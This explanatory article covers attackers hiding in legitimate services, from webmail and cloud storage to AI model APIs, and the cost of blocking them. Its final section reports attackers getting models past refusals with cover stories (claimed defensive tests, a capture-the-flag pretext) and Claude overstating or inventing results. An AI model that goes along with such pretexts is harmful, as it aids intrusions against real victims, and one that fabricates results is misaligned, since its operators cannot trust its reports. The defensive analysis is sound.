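# Attackers who hide inside services that legitimate users depend on, from webmail to AI models

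## Why a widely used service is hard to block

Hiding in a legitimate service means running part of an attack through a service that many honest people use, so that the attack's traffic looks normal and blocking the service hurts those people. In July 2025, Microsoft's incident responders found a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder continuing access, in a network that intruders had occupied for several months. As Microsoft reported in *SesameOp* (2025), the intruders left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account, and the backdoor collected them, ran them and posted the results to the same account. The intruders used features that OpenAI sells to any developer and had not broken into OpenAI. Blocking OpenAI's address at the firewall would have cut off the backdoor, but also any employees who used OpenAI for work.

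Attackers use a command and control channel to send orders to machines they have broken into and get results back. A simple way to run one is to rent a server and point the malware at it, but defenders can then block the server's address with almost no effect on anyone else. A popular website or cloud service gives better cover, and MITRE's *Web Service* (2017), an entry in the American non-profit's catalogue of attacker techniques, gives the reasons. Machines on the victim's network probably connect to the service already, so a little more traffic is hard to notice. The service also encrypts its connections, so an observer on the network can see where the data goes but cannot read it. *Threat Actors Leverage Internet Services to Enhance Data Theft* (2023), from the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, lists further advantages: hosting is cheap, the service rarely goes down, and opening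 an account takes minimal vetting.

Some security professionals call the practice "living off trusted sites". Spamhaus' *Living-Off-Trusted-Sites (LOTS) or should we say services?* (2024) argues that "services" is the better word, since attackers abuse cloud storage and content delivery networks too. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists, had to create a separate "abused legit" category for these domains because listing them in the ordinary way would produce false positives.

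### Accounts, keys and requests

AI models now belong among these services because of how companies sell them. Customers' programs send requests to a model through its provider's API (application programming interface). Each customer opens an account, which records who pays and what they have used, and receives an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. Keys are worth stealing because anyone who holds one can act as that account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets in AI credentials and victims facing hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills. Even when an account is in good standing, the customer who pays for it may not be the person sending the requests.

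The backdoor that Microsoft found used OpenAI's service only to relay messages, not to question a model. Other attackers want the model's help, so their requests are evidence, though often poor evidence because a request can be dual-use, meaning that an attacker and a defender could both make it in the same words. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from a programmer about to patch or from someone looking for a way in. The same problem arises outside computing. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and points out that the harm in answering depends on who wants to know and why. A filter that reads only the conversation must rely on what the user says about both.

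### Two older practices

Criminals who want a server that stays up can rent from a bulletproof host, a company that knowingly leases infrastructure to them and ignores complaints and court orders. This definition comes from *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies. Asking such a host to act is useless, and blocking it is harder than it sounds. Bulletproof hosts increasingly resell space inside legitimate networks, so filtering the whole network also blocks legitimate customers. A host can also get a new network number within two to five business days and move its addresses there. CISA therefore advises defenders to decide for each entry on their blocklists whether to filter a whole network, a range of addresses or a single address.

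The other practice, living off the land, needs no outside infrastructure. The intruder works with administrative tools that are already installed and trusted on the victim's machines. According to CISA's *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), this works so well because system administrators use the same tools for the same sorts of jobs, and many organisations have no record of normal use. CISA's own test teams rely on these techniques, and the defenders they test rarely notice. But the victim owns everything needed to solve the problem, and can restrict the tools and log their use without anyone's permission.

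When attackers hide in a legitimate service, the victim can examine only the infected machine, and the provider can examine only the account that sends it orders. In the OpenAI case, OpenAI identified and disabled an API key and the account behind it only after Microsoft's responders found the malware and shared their findings. OpenAI's review found only limited API calls in that account.

### When a block pays

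Collateral cost is what legitimate users lose when someone blocks a service or an account to stop an attacker. Whether to block then becomes a comparison of two quantities, with a correction. Let H be the harm that runs through the service, V the collateral cost, and d the share of the harm that would move elsewhere. The last of these measures displacement: abuse that shifts to another account, service or model after enforcement instead of stopping. A block pays only if

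(1 − d)H > V

Suppose a company has 2,000 staff who would each lose 15 minutes a day without the service. At $60 an hour, V is 2,000 × 0.25 × $60, or $30,000 a day. Suppose also that leaving the service open carries a 1-in-500 chance each day of an intrusion that costs $200,000, so H is $400 a day. Even if no attacker moved to another service, blocking this one would cost the company $75 for every dollar of loss it avoided. The block would break even only if the daily chance of an intrusion reached 15 per cent. If half the harm moved to another service, the block would save only $200 a day, and the chance would have to reach 30 per cent.

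With the same figures, V drops to $390 for a service that only 26 people need. That is just under H, so blocking it is worthwhile as long as hardly any of the harm moves elsewhere. Recorded Future similarly advises companies to block the services their staff do not use and study the rest.

*Optimal Source-Based Filtering of Malicious Traffic* (2010) makes a similar comparison for network filters. It scores a set of filters by CD + W × UBIP, where CD is collateral damage, UBIP is the number of bad addresses left unblocked, and W is a weight for how much the operator minds them. A lower score is better. A filter that blocks b bad addresses and does c in damage to honest users adds c to the first term and subtracts Wb from the second, so it is worth adding when Wb is greater than c. This is the inequality above with d set to zero.

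Leaving d out is reasonable for a flood of junk traffic from fixed addresses, but much less so for an intruder who is already inside a network and can point the malware at a different service. The value of d also depends on whose harm is counted. If an attacker gives up on one company and attacks its neighbour instead, the abuse has stopped for the first company but only moved for everyone else. Displaced abuse doesn't always do the same damage in its new location, and only the harm it still does there should count towards d. CISA hopes for some displacement, since filters on bulletproof hosts may push criminals towards legitimate providers who respond to complaints.

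The size of V depends largely on which service the attacker hides in. Some of the best measurements come from research on censorship, where the blocker is a government. Snowflake is a system that helps people get round censorship by passing their traffic through a large, changing set of proxies. According to *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026), internet service providers' networks held more than 80 per cent of the proxies, and blocking those networks would affect under 10 per cent of popular domains. Hosting networks held under 15 per cent of the proxies, but blocking them would affect over 80 per cent of popular domains, and the disruption rose steeply once the blocklist included a major cloud such as Amazon's. *Censorship Resistance* (2014) observes that designers of censorship-resistance tools exploit this by making their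 traffic resemble something the censor cannot do without. V protects attackers in the same way.

Network operators often miss the harm that blocking does to legitimate users because they have no way to measure it. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting* gives two reasons why blocking an address can block the wrong people. Several users may share the address at the same time, and it may pass from one user to another.

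### What an outsider can block, and what a provider can

Anyone but the provider sees encrypted traffic going to addresses that all the service's customers share, so blocking an address can cut off other customers too. An Austrian court trying to stop 14 websites ordered internet providers to block 11 addresses belonging to Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a great many sites. Thousands of unrelated sites became unreachable for two days.

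A company can do better than that on its own network by checking which machine and program is making the connection, since a file server has little reason to contact a chatbot. It may also be able to admit some accounts and refuse others, but only with the provider's help. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes such a feature for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The company's network adds a label to each request, and Anthropic checks the label and refuses any organisation that is not on the approved list. GitHub, the code-hosting service, has a similar feature. An approved list does not help when the intruder is using an approved account. Mascellino (2026), in *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries*, reported on malware that can fall back on its victims' own API keys.

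A service's provider can act against a single account. In February 2026 Google disabled the accounts and cloud projects of a suspected Chinese espionage group whose malware read its commands from cells in Google Sheets. It also cut off the group's access to the spreadsheets, while Google Sheets went on working for everyone else. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026) counts 53 victims in 42 countries. Any one of them could have blocked Google Sheets, but its own staff would have lost the service, and this would not have helped the other 52.

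In the formula, a provider's V is only what one account holder would lose, multiplied by the chance that the holder is honest. If a ban would cost an honest customer $1,000 a day and the provider is 90 per cent sure it has found an attacker, V is $100 a day, compared with $30,000 for the company in the earlier example. This is why Recorded Future advises victims to contact the service's vendors, who "alone have the capability to effectively stop the abuse".

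A provider that can stop abuse may lack the motive to do so. It pays for vetting and loses the fees of the customers it turns away, while most of the harm falls on strangers. Spamhaus says many companies enable abuse because they do not vet customers properly or handle complaints promptly, and that this makes business sense in the short run. The debate has therefore moved from what victims should block to what providers should do, and how far anyone should make them do it.

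### Four views and two questions

Some people want AI providers to use request-level safeguards, which are rules or classifiers that allow or block each request based on its content. Others prefer account-level monitoring, which judges an account, or a group of linked accounts, by its behaviour over time. A third group would have providers check who their customers are, using know-your-customer (KYC) rules like those that banks follow, and offer trusted access, meaning fewer restrictions on sensitive capabilities for users who pass the checks. A fourth group would keep access open and put the effort into defending the targets. They argue that restrictions burden honest users, while attackers can turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider monitoring them.

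In practice, providers combine these approaches. OpenAI's scheme for cybersecurity work uses a model trained to refuse clearly malicious requests, classifiers that look for suspicious activity, and identity-based access for defenders. People disagree about which part to rely on most, and the answer depends on two questions that correspond to V and d.

If a provider cannot tell attackers from customers, every ban risks falling on an honest user and V rises again. Screening individual requests works only if their content reveals the attacker. Monitoring accounts is meant to catch patterns that appear over weeks but not in any single message, so *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats whether a monitor keeps any memory between judgements as a basic design choice. Wybitul doubts that anything a user types can show whether they are an attacker, and wants credentials from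 outside the conversation. But credentials burden legitimate users too. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes the objection that KYC for cloud providers conflicts with privacy rules, and Ansari (2026) writes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring each query affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring training runs does.

Banning an attacker may only move the abuse elsewhere, because the attacker may open another account, steal a key, switch to a rival's model or download one. Supporters of open access think nearly all the abuse moves this way, at least for the attackers who matter most. Supporters of identity checks think a new identity is hard enough to get that less of it would. Even a provider that never banned the wrong customer would gain nothing if every attacker it banned came back the next morning under another name.

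## How abuse moved into webmail and cloud services

Criminals hid behind free webmail before they hid behind cloud storage. Anyone can open a Gmail or Outlook account in a few minutes, and its mail comes from the same servers and domain name as other users' mail.

### Webmail and borrowed reputation

Much of the evidence a mail filter uses to assess a message concerns the sender. The filter first checks whether the delivering server's network address is on a blocklist such as Spamhaus's. It then checks whether the message really came from the domain after the @ sign, using the domain owner's published list of servers allowed to send its mail and the digital signature the owner adds to each message. If the domain is confirmed, the filter looks at its record, including its age, how much mail it sends and how often recipients mark that mail as spam. The filter combines the resulting reputation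 score with its analysis of the message's text, links and attachments.

Suppose a fraudster sends 500 messages and recipients report 400 of them. If the messages came from a newly registered domain, its complaint rate is 80 per cent, and filters will soon refuse all its mail. If they came from a free provider that had already sent the filter's users a billion messages and drawn two million complaints, the provider's complaint rate stays at 0.2 per cent. Signature checks don't help either, because the message really did come from the provider's domain and the checks don't show who holds the account.

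A company could refuse all mail from free providers, but it would lose job applicants, private customers and small suppliers.

Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an employee, a supplier or another trusted party and asks for money or confidential information, relies heavily on free webmail. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, publishes quarterly figures on it from its member Fortra, a security company that examines thousands of attempts. According to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026), fraudsters launched 72 per cent of attempts from free webmail and used Gmail in 53 per cent of those cases. The overall share has barely changed from 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 (APWG, 2024), and APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026) gives 74 per cent for the third quarter of 2025 and 69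 per cent for the fourth. Gmail's share of the scammers' webmail accounts has changed more, falling from 70 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. Fraudsters may have moved to other free providers, or a different mix of gangs may have been at work.

The 72 per cent figure shows that most of these fraudsters see no need to register a domain or break into somebody's mailbox. It partly reflects how many people use these providers. Because it is a share of the fraud, it does not measure how likely a message from Gmail is to be fraudulent.

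The messages also contain little that a filter can detect. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million of these attacks in the first quarter of 2026 and found that most were generic, low-effort opening messages. According to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), Fortra has seen more phishers begin with what looks like an ordinary business inquiry and send a link only after the victim replies. Victims in the United States reported losing more than $3 billion to business email compromise in 2025.

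Bulk spam depends less on free accounts than fraud does. SC Media, citing the email-security company VIPRE, reported that almost a third of spam campaigns in the third quarter of 2025 used free accounts. One reason may be that free providers limit how many messages an account can send in a day, which hampers an advertiser of fake pills far more than a fraudster who needs one reply. Spammers also take over accounts that already have a good reputation. According to TechRadar, VIPRE found that 33 per cent of commercial spam in early 2026 came through compromised accounts.

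Some legitimate websites have addresses that forward visitors to any other page, so phishers can also send links that begin with a trusted name. VIPRE found this technique in more than 90 per cent of phishing links.

The fake pages at the end of those links often rely on large companies as well. Fortra asks hosting companies to take down phishing sites on behalf of its clients, and records which company it had to ask. In the second quarter of 2026, Cloudflare accounted for 34 per cent of the sites, Amazon for 11 per cent, Microsoft for 7 per cent and Google for 3 per cent. Their combined share was 55 per cent, down from 56 per cent in the first quarter. Cloudflare's share may include sites hosted elsewhere, because its proxy service hides where a site is really hosted. Blocking such a site by its address can also block legitimate sites that share the address, as in the Austrian court case.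 Two little-known companies, RouterHosting and Node Host, made up another 21 per cent.

### Malware on ordinary websites

For its 2023 study, the source of the advice to block services that staff don't use, Recorded Future examined more than 400 malware families (groups of programs that share code) from 2021 and 2022. A quarter of them relied on a legitimate service somewhere in their infrastructure. That share varied a good deal with the type of malware, as did what the malware used the services for.

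| Type of malware | Families studied | Share using a legitimate service | A main use among those families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infostealers, which copy passwords and files | 116 | 37% | Sending out stolen data (72%) |
| Mobile malware | 36 | 17% | Looking up the address of the attacker's own server (50%) |
| Backdoors and remote-access tools | 106 | 15% | Running the whole command and control channel (38%) |
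| Loaders, which install other malware | 50 | 14% | Delivering the next program (71%) |

The last column is based on small numbers. Fourteen per cent of 50 loaders is seven families, and 71 per cent of seven is five. The infostealer figures are more reliable. A plausible explanation for them is that an infostealer only has to send stolen data somewhere, and its developers often sell it to people with little technical skill, who would rather not run a server. Cloud storage was the most popular kind of service, with 43 families, followed by messaging apps with 30. Telegram made up two-thirds of the messaging cases. It is free and easy to program for, and both office workers and criminals use it.

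Recorded Future thought the practice was growing but said it lacked comparable data to show this. The nearest earlier figure was a 2016 finding that 9 per cent of malware samples could use legitimate services for command and control. That study counted samples while Recorded Future counted families, so the two figures cannot be compared directly.

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a 2023 study of malware that uses web applications, Yao, Fuller and colleagues measured the trend with one method throughout. Malware often contacts a popular website just to check whether the machine is online, so a connection alone doesn't prove abuse. The content the malware was meant to fetch has also often disappeared by the time a researcher looks. Their tool, Marsea, therefore runs the malware with stand-in values in place of the website's response, follows each path the program could take, and traces where the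 data goes. If the program writes the data to a file, runs it or acts on it as a command, Marsea records abuse. If the program does nothing with it, Marsea treats the visit as a connection test.

Yao and colleagues drew 1,000 Windows malware samples at random for each year from 2020 to 2022 from VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for scanning. The number that relied entirely on web applications rose from 53 in 2020 to 141 in 2021 and 173 in 2022, while the number that relied entirely on the attackers' own servers fell from 942 in 2020 to 813 in 2022. Only 35 samples across the three years used both, which suggests that attackers who switch tend to switch completely. Each sample had at least five antivirus detections, so the count leaves out malware that fewer antivirus tools detect, and the true share using web applications could be higher.

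Yao and colleagues then added 7,000 samples that Netskope, a cloud-security company, already suspected of using web applications. Across all 10,000, they confirmed 893 cases of abuse, spanning 97 malware families and 29 services. Attackers abused Google Drive most often, and 263 samples downloaded and ran a program from it. But 32 per cent of the Netskope samples were only testing their connection. So even a specialist company raises many false alarms when its main clue is contact with a popular website.

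### How quickly providers acted

On average, attackers created a file, post or account 253 days before the malware that used it first appeared on VirusTotal. That average covers only content that was still online when Yao and colleagues looked, not content that providers had already removed, so it probably makes the overall response look slower than it was. Even so, 48 per cent of the confirmed samples had live content to use, and attackers had kept updating some of it long after the malware was known.

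The researchers reported 129 pieces of malicious content to 15 providers, along with evidence of how malware used each one. The providers had removed 65 by the time the paper was published. Pastebin, a site for sharing text, removed all 13 of the posts reported to it, in a day on average. Google removed 11 of 42, in 138 days on average, and GitHub removed one of 27, in 103 days. The 13 providers other than Google and GitHub removed 53 of 60. Georgia Tech (2023), where most of the team worked, later reported that 79.8 per cent of the content had been removed, so presumably more came down after the paper's count.

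The two slowest providers were also among the hardest for an outsider to block. Google's reporting form had no place to attach evidence, and the researchers could not track a report after filing it. A provider may also refuse to act on a complaint as a matter of policy. According to Recorded Future, the gaming platform Steam left up profiles in which an infostealer's operators had hidden their server's address, because it had decided that letting users share information on their profiles mattered more than acting on the complaint.

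When a provider cooperates, it can remove much more than the reported item. One malicious post led Yao and colleagues to 46 others by the same Pastebin user. A program in one of those led them to a second user with 30 more, and Pastebin took down all 76. A company defending its own network would have seen at most one machine fetching one post.

Attackers also keep alternatives ready. In Recorded Future's study, 68.5 per cent of the malware families that used legitimate services used more than one. BlueBravo, an espionage group, had already used Trello, Firebase and Dropbox before it moved from the note-taking service Notion to Microsoft OneDrive.

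Later evidence is mostly about accounts that attackers open themselves. Recorded Future's *Cloud Threat Hunting and Defense Landscape* (2025) rates abuse of these accounts as very common, and much more common than abuse of hijacked cloud accounts. It notes that cloud companies do little to check new customers, usually discover the abuse only after an attack, and cannot stop a customer from moving to a competitor. These are analysts' ratings rather than counts, but they agree with what academics had already found by trying to become customers.

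### Criminal hosts inside respectable networks

The bulletproof hosts described earlier once ran their own networks, so a defender could block an entire network and lose almost no legitimate traffic. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine*, a 2017 study by Alrwais, Liao and colleagues, showed that these hosts had since signed up as resellers with ordinary hosting companies. Those companies lease servers and blocks of addresses at a discount to small firms, which then rent them out.

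In July 2016 Alrwais and colleagues looked up who held each of 30,000 IP addresses from a commercial blocklist. Only 50, or 0.17 per cent, belonged to networks with a reputation for bulletproof hosting. The rest were in legitimate companies' networks, and about 80 per cent were in smaller blocks that those companies had split off from their own address space.

Alrwais and colleagues trained a classifier to identify malicious address blocks so that defenders could filter only those. Its 14 features came mainly from the public registers of who holds which addresses and from records of which websites had used them. On labelled examples it found 98 per cent of the malicious blocks, and 1.5 per cent of the blocks it flagged were innocent. A more cautious version, run over the whole address space, flagged about 39,000 blocks in some 3,200 networks. The method relies on hosting companies recording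 their resellers honestly in the registers. A company that stopped doing so would hide its bad customers, though the researchers point out that this would itself be suspicious.

They also tested how hard it was to join a reseller programme, applying to two companies with a false name and address, an anonymously registered website and a working phone number. One company confirmed the phone number by text message. The other telephoned, but the call was mostly a sales pitch. Within days the researchers had servers from both, for $79 and $215 a month. Neither company detected the false identity, though two applications are a small sample and the researchers had picked companies known for reseller programmes.

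By August 2026, the security company Intel 471 was reporting that criminals now typically rent disposable virtual servers in the cloud and change addresses before blocklists catch up.

### Russia's attempt to block Telegram

Legitimate services may shelter criminals because blocking those services would do too much harm. Russia's ban on Telegram was a good test of this because the government had power over every internet provider in the country. A court had ordered the ban because the company refused to give the security services access to users' encrypted messages, and the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, began to enforce it on 16 April 2018.

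At first the regulator told internet providers to block Telegram's own addresses. Telegram responded by routing its traffic through rented space in Amazon's and Google's clouds, so the regulator began blocking addresses there too. Meduza (2018), an independent Russian news site, reported that the regulator blocked hundreds of thousands of Amazon addresses, then more than a million of Google's, and that the total was close to 16 million within a day or so. According to Fortune's *How Telegram Is Trying to Dodge Russia’s Service Ban* (2018), much of this came from blocking just 18 of the two companies' sub-networks. The total had reached almost 18 million by 26 April, according to The Moscow Times' *Amazon, Google Still Uncooperative in Telegram Ban, Says Russian Regulator* (2018). That is about one in every 240 possible addresses in IPv4, the internet's older and still dominant addressing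 system.

When Russia tried to block Telegram in 2018, many users could still reach it, while hundreds of unrelated services had trouble. In Human Rights Watch's *Russia's Internet War and its Collateral Damage* (2018), Tanya Lokshina describes a weekend in Moscow when she could not buy her child's shoes on Amazon, use Google Search or check in for a flight. Meduza's *The damage done* (2018) lists dozens of other disruptions, including a dentist who could not scan teeth. Meduza could not prove that the blocking had caused each of them, and the regulator denied that it had caused any. But the regulator's head, Alexander Zharov, admitted in an interview that the authorities had shut down whole networks, some with over half a million addresses used by unrelated, law-abiding companies.

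The regulator was also asking Amazon and Google for help, since either company could have closed Telegram's accounts without affecting other customers. The regulator said talks with Amazon had not produced "positive results, perhaps for political reasons". Russia gave up the ban in 2020.

The 2018 block failed and caused a lot of disruption, but governments may still sometimes accept such disruption. In June 2026 The Irish Times' *'Nothing works'* (2026) reported that Russia's intelligence services were shutting down the internet itself, and that Russians had gone back to cash and paper maps. Even pro-war reporters and regional governors objected. The next month the FSB, Russia's security service, charged Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in absentia with assisting terrorism, according to Коммерсантъ's *Какие претензии предъявляли к Telegram в России и за рубежом* (2026), which also counted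 16 countries that had at some time restricted the app. A company that depends on Google Drive will almost never block it, but a government at war may accept a great deal of disruption to its own citizens.

### Domain fronting and who ended it

Russia could not force the cloud companies to drop a customer. That same month, the companies chose to end a similar protection, and it disappeared almost immediately.

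An encrypted web connection carries the name of its destination twice, once outside the encryption, where the network can read it, and once inside, where only the receiving server can. The two names normally match. Domain fronting puts a popular name, such as google.com, on the outside and the real destination on the inside. If the same cloud company serves both sites, its server decrypts the traffic, reads the inner name and forwards the traffic to the real destination. A censor sees a visit to Google and must either block Google or let the traffic through.

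David Fifield and colleagues described the method in a 2015 paper, *Blocking-resistant communication through domain fronting*. By then Tor, a network that hides where its users connect from, already had a working version called meek. According to SentinelOne's *Privacy 2019*, meek let Tor users in heavily censored countries connect through Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, and their traffic looked much like any other secure web browsing. The messaging app Signal and the circumvention tools Psiphon and Lantern also used domain fronting.

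Domain fronting suited intruders as well as it suited people evading censorship. In 2017 the security company FireEye reported that APT29, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence, had installed meek, a censorship-evasion tool, on its victims' machines so that its connections looked like traffic to Google. *Domain Fronting*, a blogger's history of the technique, describes how the makers of Cobalt Strike, a toolkit for testing a company's defences that criminals also use, added fronting as a feature. Victims of an intrusion like APT29's faced the same problem as censors, because blocking the spies meant blocking Google.

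Google and Amazon ended domain fronting on their services in April 2018. The change was technically small. According to Lantern, the companies' servers now check that the outer name matches the inner one. Meek, Psiphon, Lantern and Signal had to stop using the technique or move to other services. According to the blogger's history, Russia's pursuit of Telegram forced the companies to act. The timing fits, but Google said only that it had never supported domain fronting and that a planned software change had ended it. Amazon described its change as protection for its customers and mentioned malware.

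Russia had blocked almost 18 million addresses without managing to shut out Telegram. Google and Amazon ended domain fronting for everyone by checking that the outer and inner names of a connection matched. No censor had been willing to accept the disruption needed to close that route. In principle, a cloud company can avoid cutting off everyone by acting against only the customer who owns the inner destination. But APT29 was using Tor's own relay, so the spies and the people escaping censorship reached Google through a single account, and closing it would have cut off both.

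## How abuse moved into AI model services

When APT29 hid behind Google in 2017, it needed Google only to carry its traffic. Some intruders now use AI services in the same way. Others use the model itself, many of them through somebody else's account. How much of an attack the provider can see depends largely on what the attacker wants from the service.

Most public information about this abuse comes from providers describing operations they caught. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical of misuse. Reports like this are good evidence of what attackers have managed to do and what a provider could see, but not of how common each kind of abuse is, since providers cannot describe operations they missed.

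### Passing messages through an AI service

SesameOp, a backdoor that Microsoft's responders found in July 2025, received its orders through OpenAI's Assistants API. The API lets developers build customised chatbots and stores their settings and conversations on OpenAI's servers. SesameOp used only this storage and never queried a model. According to Microsoft's analysis, published that November, each infected machine had its own entry in the OpenAI account. The backdoor read a label on the entry to find out whether to wait or collect an order. It deleted each order after collecting it, and later posted the results under a different label for the intruders to pick up.

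The victim's network carried encrypted traffic to OpenAI from what looked like a developer's tool. OpenAI held the messages but could not have made sense of them, because the intruders had encrypted them separately before posting them. Only Microsoft's responders could tell what the account was for, because they had reverse-engineered the backdoor.

A filter on harmful content would not have caught this attack. Microsoft found that the backdoor used none of the features that run a model, which fits OpenAI's finding that the account made only limited API calls. Storing scrambled text without ever running a model might have looked suspicious, but a legitimate customer who encrypts confidential data and is slow to finish a project could do much the same. OpenAI planned to retire the Assistants API in August 2026, which would have broken SesameOp, but other features that store customers' text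 could serve the same purpose.

OpenAI could disable a key and an account, but Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* showed in an experiment that an intruder needs neither to relay messages through web-based AI assistants that can open links.

Criminals also use AI services to host bait. In December 2025 Google's analysts began seeing advertisements that led to shared chatbot conversations on the real websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok. The criminals had steered the chatbot into presenting a harmful command as the fix for a common computer problem, and people who ran it installed a program that stole their passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. A company's web filter would have registered an employee's visit to a well-known chatbot. The provider could see much more than OpenAI could with SesameOp, because the conversation was in plain text on its own site, and it could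 also take the page down.

### Malware that sends requests to a model

Some malware now queries an AI model while it runs. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described the first such programs Google had found, including PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. The February edition (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) added HONESTCUE. The same month, the security company ESET (2026) announced that it had discovered PROMPTSPY, which runs on Android phones.

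| Malware | Model | What it asks for | Seen in real attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Google's Gemini | New versions of its own code that antivirus software will not recognise | No; still in development |
| HONESTCUE | Google's Gemini | A short program that downloads a file and runs it | Probably at the proof-of-concept stage |
| PROMPTSPY | Google's Gemini | Where to tap on the phone's screen so that the malware stays open | Not on ESET's customers' devices |
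| PROMPTSTEAL | Alibaba's Qwen, hosted by Hugging Face | Commands that copy documents and gather details of the computer | Yes, against Ukraine |

These requests differ widely in how suspicious they look. PROMPTFLUX sent Gemini open requests for code that would get past antivirus software, and one version requested a complete rewrite every hour. A filter on requests has a fair chance of stopping that. HONESTCUE requested something that ordinary installers do all the time, and Google's analysts thought it unlikely that anyone would consider the request malicious without knowing about the malware around it. The harm was in the downloaded file. The developer kept some of these files on Discord's servers, so Gemini had no part in writing or delivering them. PROMPTSPY sent Gemini a description of the buttons on the screen and requested the one to press, much as an app-testing tool might.

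Calling a model also gives malware a weak point. PROMPTFLUX carried its API key in its code, so anyone who obtained a copy also obtained the key. A provider can trace a key to an account and disable it, and every copy that depends on that key then loses access to the model. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX.

PROMPTSPY's developers seem to have expected this. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the operators can send new Gemini keys to infected phones from their own server without reinstalling anything. ESET and Google differ over how much the AI matters. ESET found Gemini in only a minor part of the program, with a fixed model and prompt. Google found that another part adds the goal to the prompt, and concluded that the developers meant Gemini to take on other tasks later. On either reading, PROMPTSPY's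 main function, letting the attackers see and control the phone remotely, works without Gemini. Google disabled the assets it connected to this malware too, but cutting off a model does not remove the malware from the phone.

PROMPTSTEAL is the strongest evidence that attackers now use this technique in real operations. APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine in the first live operation in which Google's analysts saw malware query a language model. The program posed as an image generator and probably used stolen access tokens to query a Qwen model hosted on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could revoke the tokens, but the model is open-weight, so APT28 could also run it on its own server.

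### The model as a worker with a cover story

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

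The operators used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Companies do pay outsiders to try to break into their networks, and the group mostly used the same open-source tools as those testers. Its software split each intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate in isolation, and the instance doing it had no information about the purpose of the others.

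Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. Claude also overstated its results and sometimes invented them, such as by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its findings.

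The cover story made individual requests plausible, but it did not explain the pattern. At its busiest, the group sent thousands of requests, several a second, and Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as it found them. The group appears to have handed its access to other teams after breaking in, and Anthropic could not see what those teams did without Claude.

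Google reported that an attacker linked to China asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a system the attacker had already broken into, and Gemini declined to give a detailed answer. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, in which security enthusiasts practise breaking into machines set up for that purpose, and Gemini helped. After that, the attacker opened many of its requests with the same claim. Google notes that the same questions would be harmless from a real contestant.

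Attackers who ask a model for help may have to reveal parts of their operation to it. An Iranian state-sponsored group known as Muddy Water told Gemini that it was a student finishing a university project, or that it was writing a paper, and then asked for help with a script. The script contained the address of the group's command and control server and the encryption key for its messages, which Google used to disrupt the campaign. In the SesameOp case, OpenAI had learned no such details from the account because the intruders never needed to explain to a model what they were doing.

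#### A Russian-linked group

Anthropic's 2026 report describes two larger operations and mentions no cover story in either. One involved a Russian speaker using the name JackPoterz. Anthropic considers this operation consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29, so the group that once hid its traffic behind Google may now be using Claude. The operation mainly targeted Ukrainian and European ministries, embassies, military bodies and makers of drone parts. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority.

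The group had automated much of its work with AI, from registering web addresses to sending phishing messages and sorting stolen data. It also had AI agents check whether security products had begun to recognise its malware and, if so, rebuild the malware until it went undetected. Security companies normally slow an espionage group down by publishing ways to recognise its tools, which forces it to spend time on new ones. Anthropic worries that automation lets the attacker replace its tools with little effort.

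CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the campaign hit more than 20 organisations. Anthropic's figure is broader because it includes organisations the group targeted in planning and reconnaissance as well as in live operations.

This is one of the few cases where two companies have described the same operation from different sides. The group broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests towards its malware. Microsoft, which published a report on that technique in July 2026, had studied the theft and the delivery of the malware, while Anthropic could see the plans and the software behind them.

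#### An operation run partly by students

The people behind the other operation speak Chinese and probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were computing undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for a job in offensive security at another. The group targeted about fifty organisations. It broke into an education-technology company and took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data. It also retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

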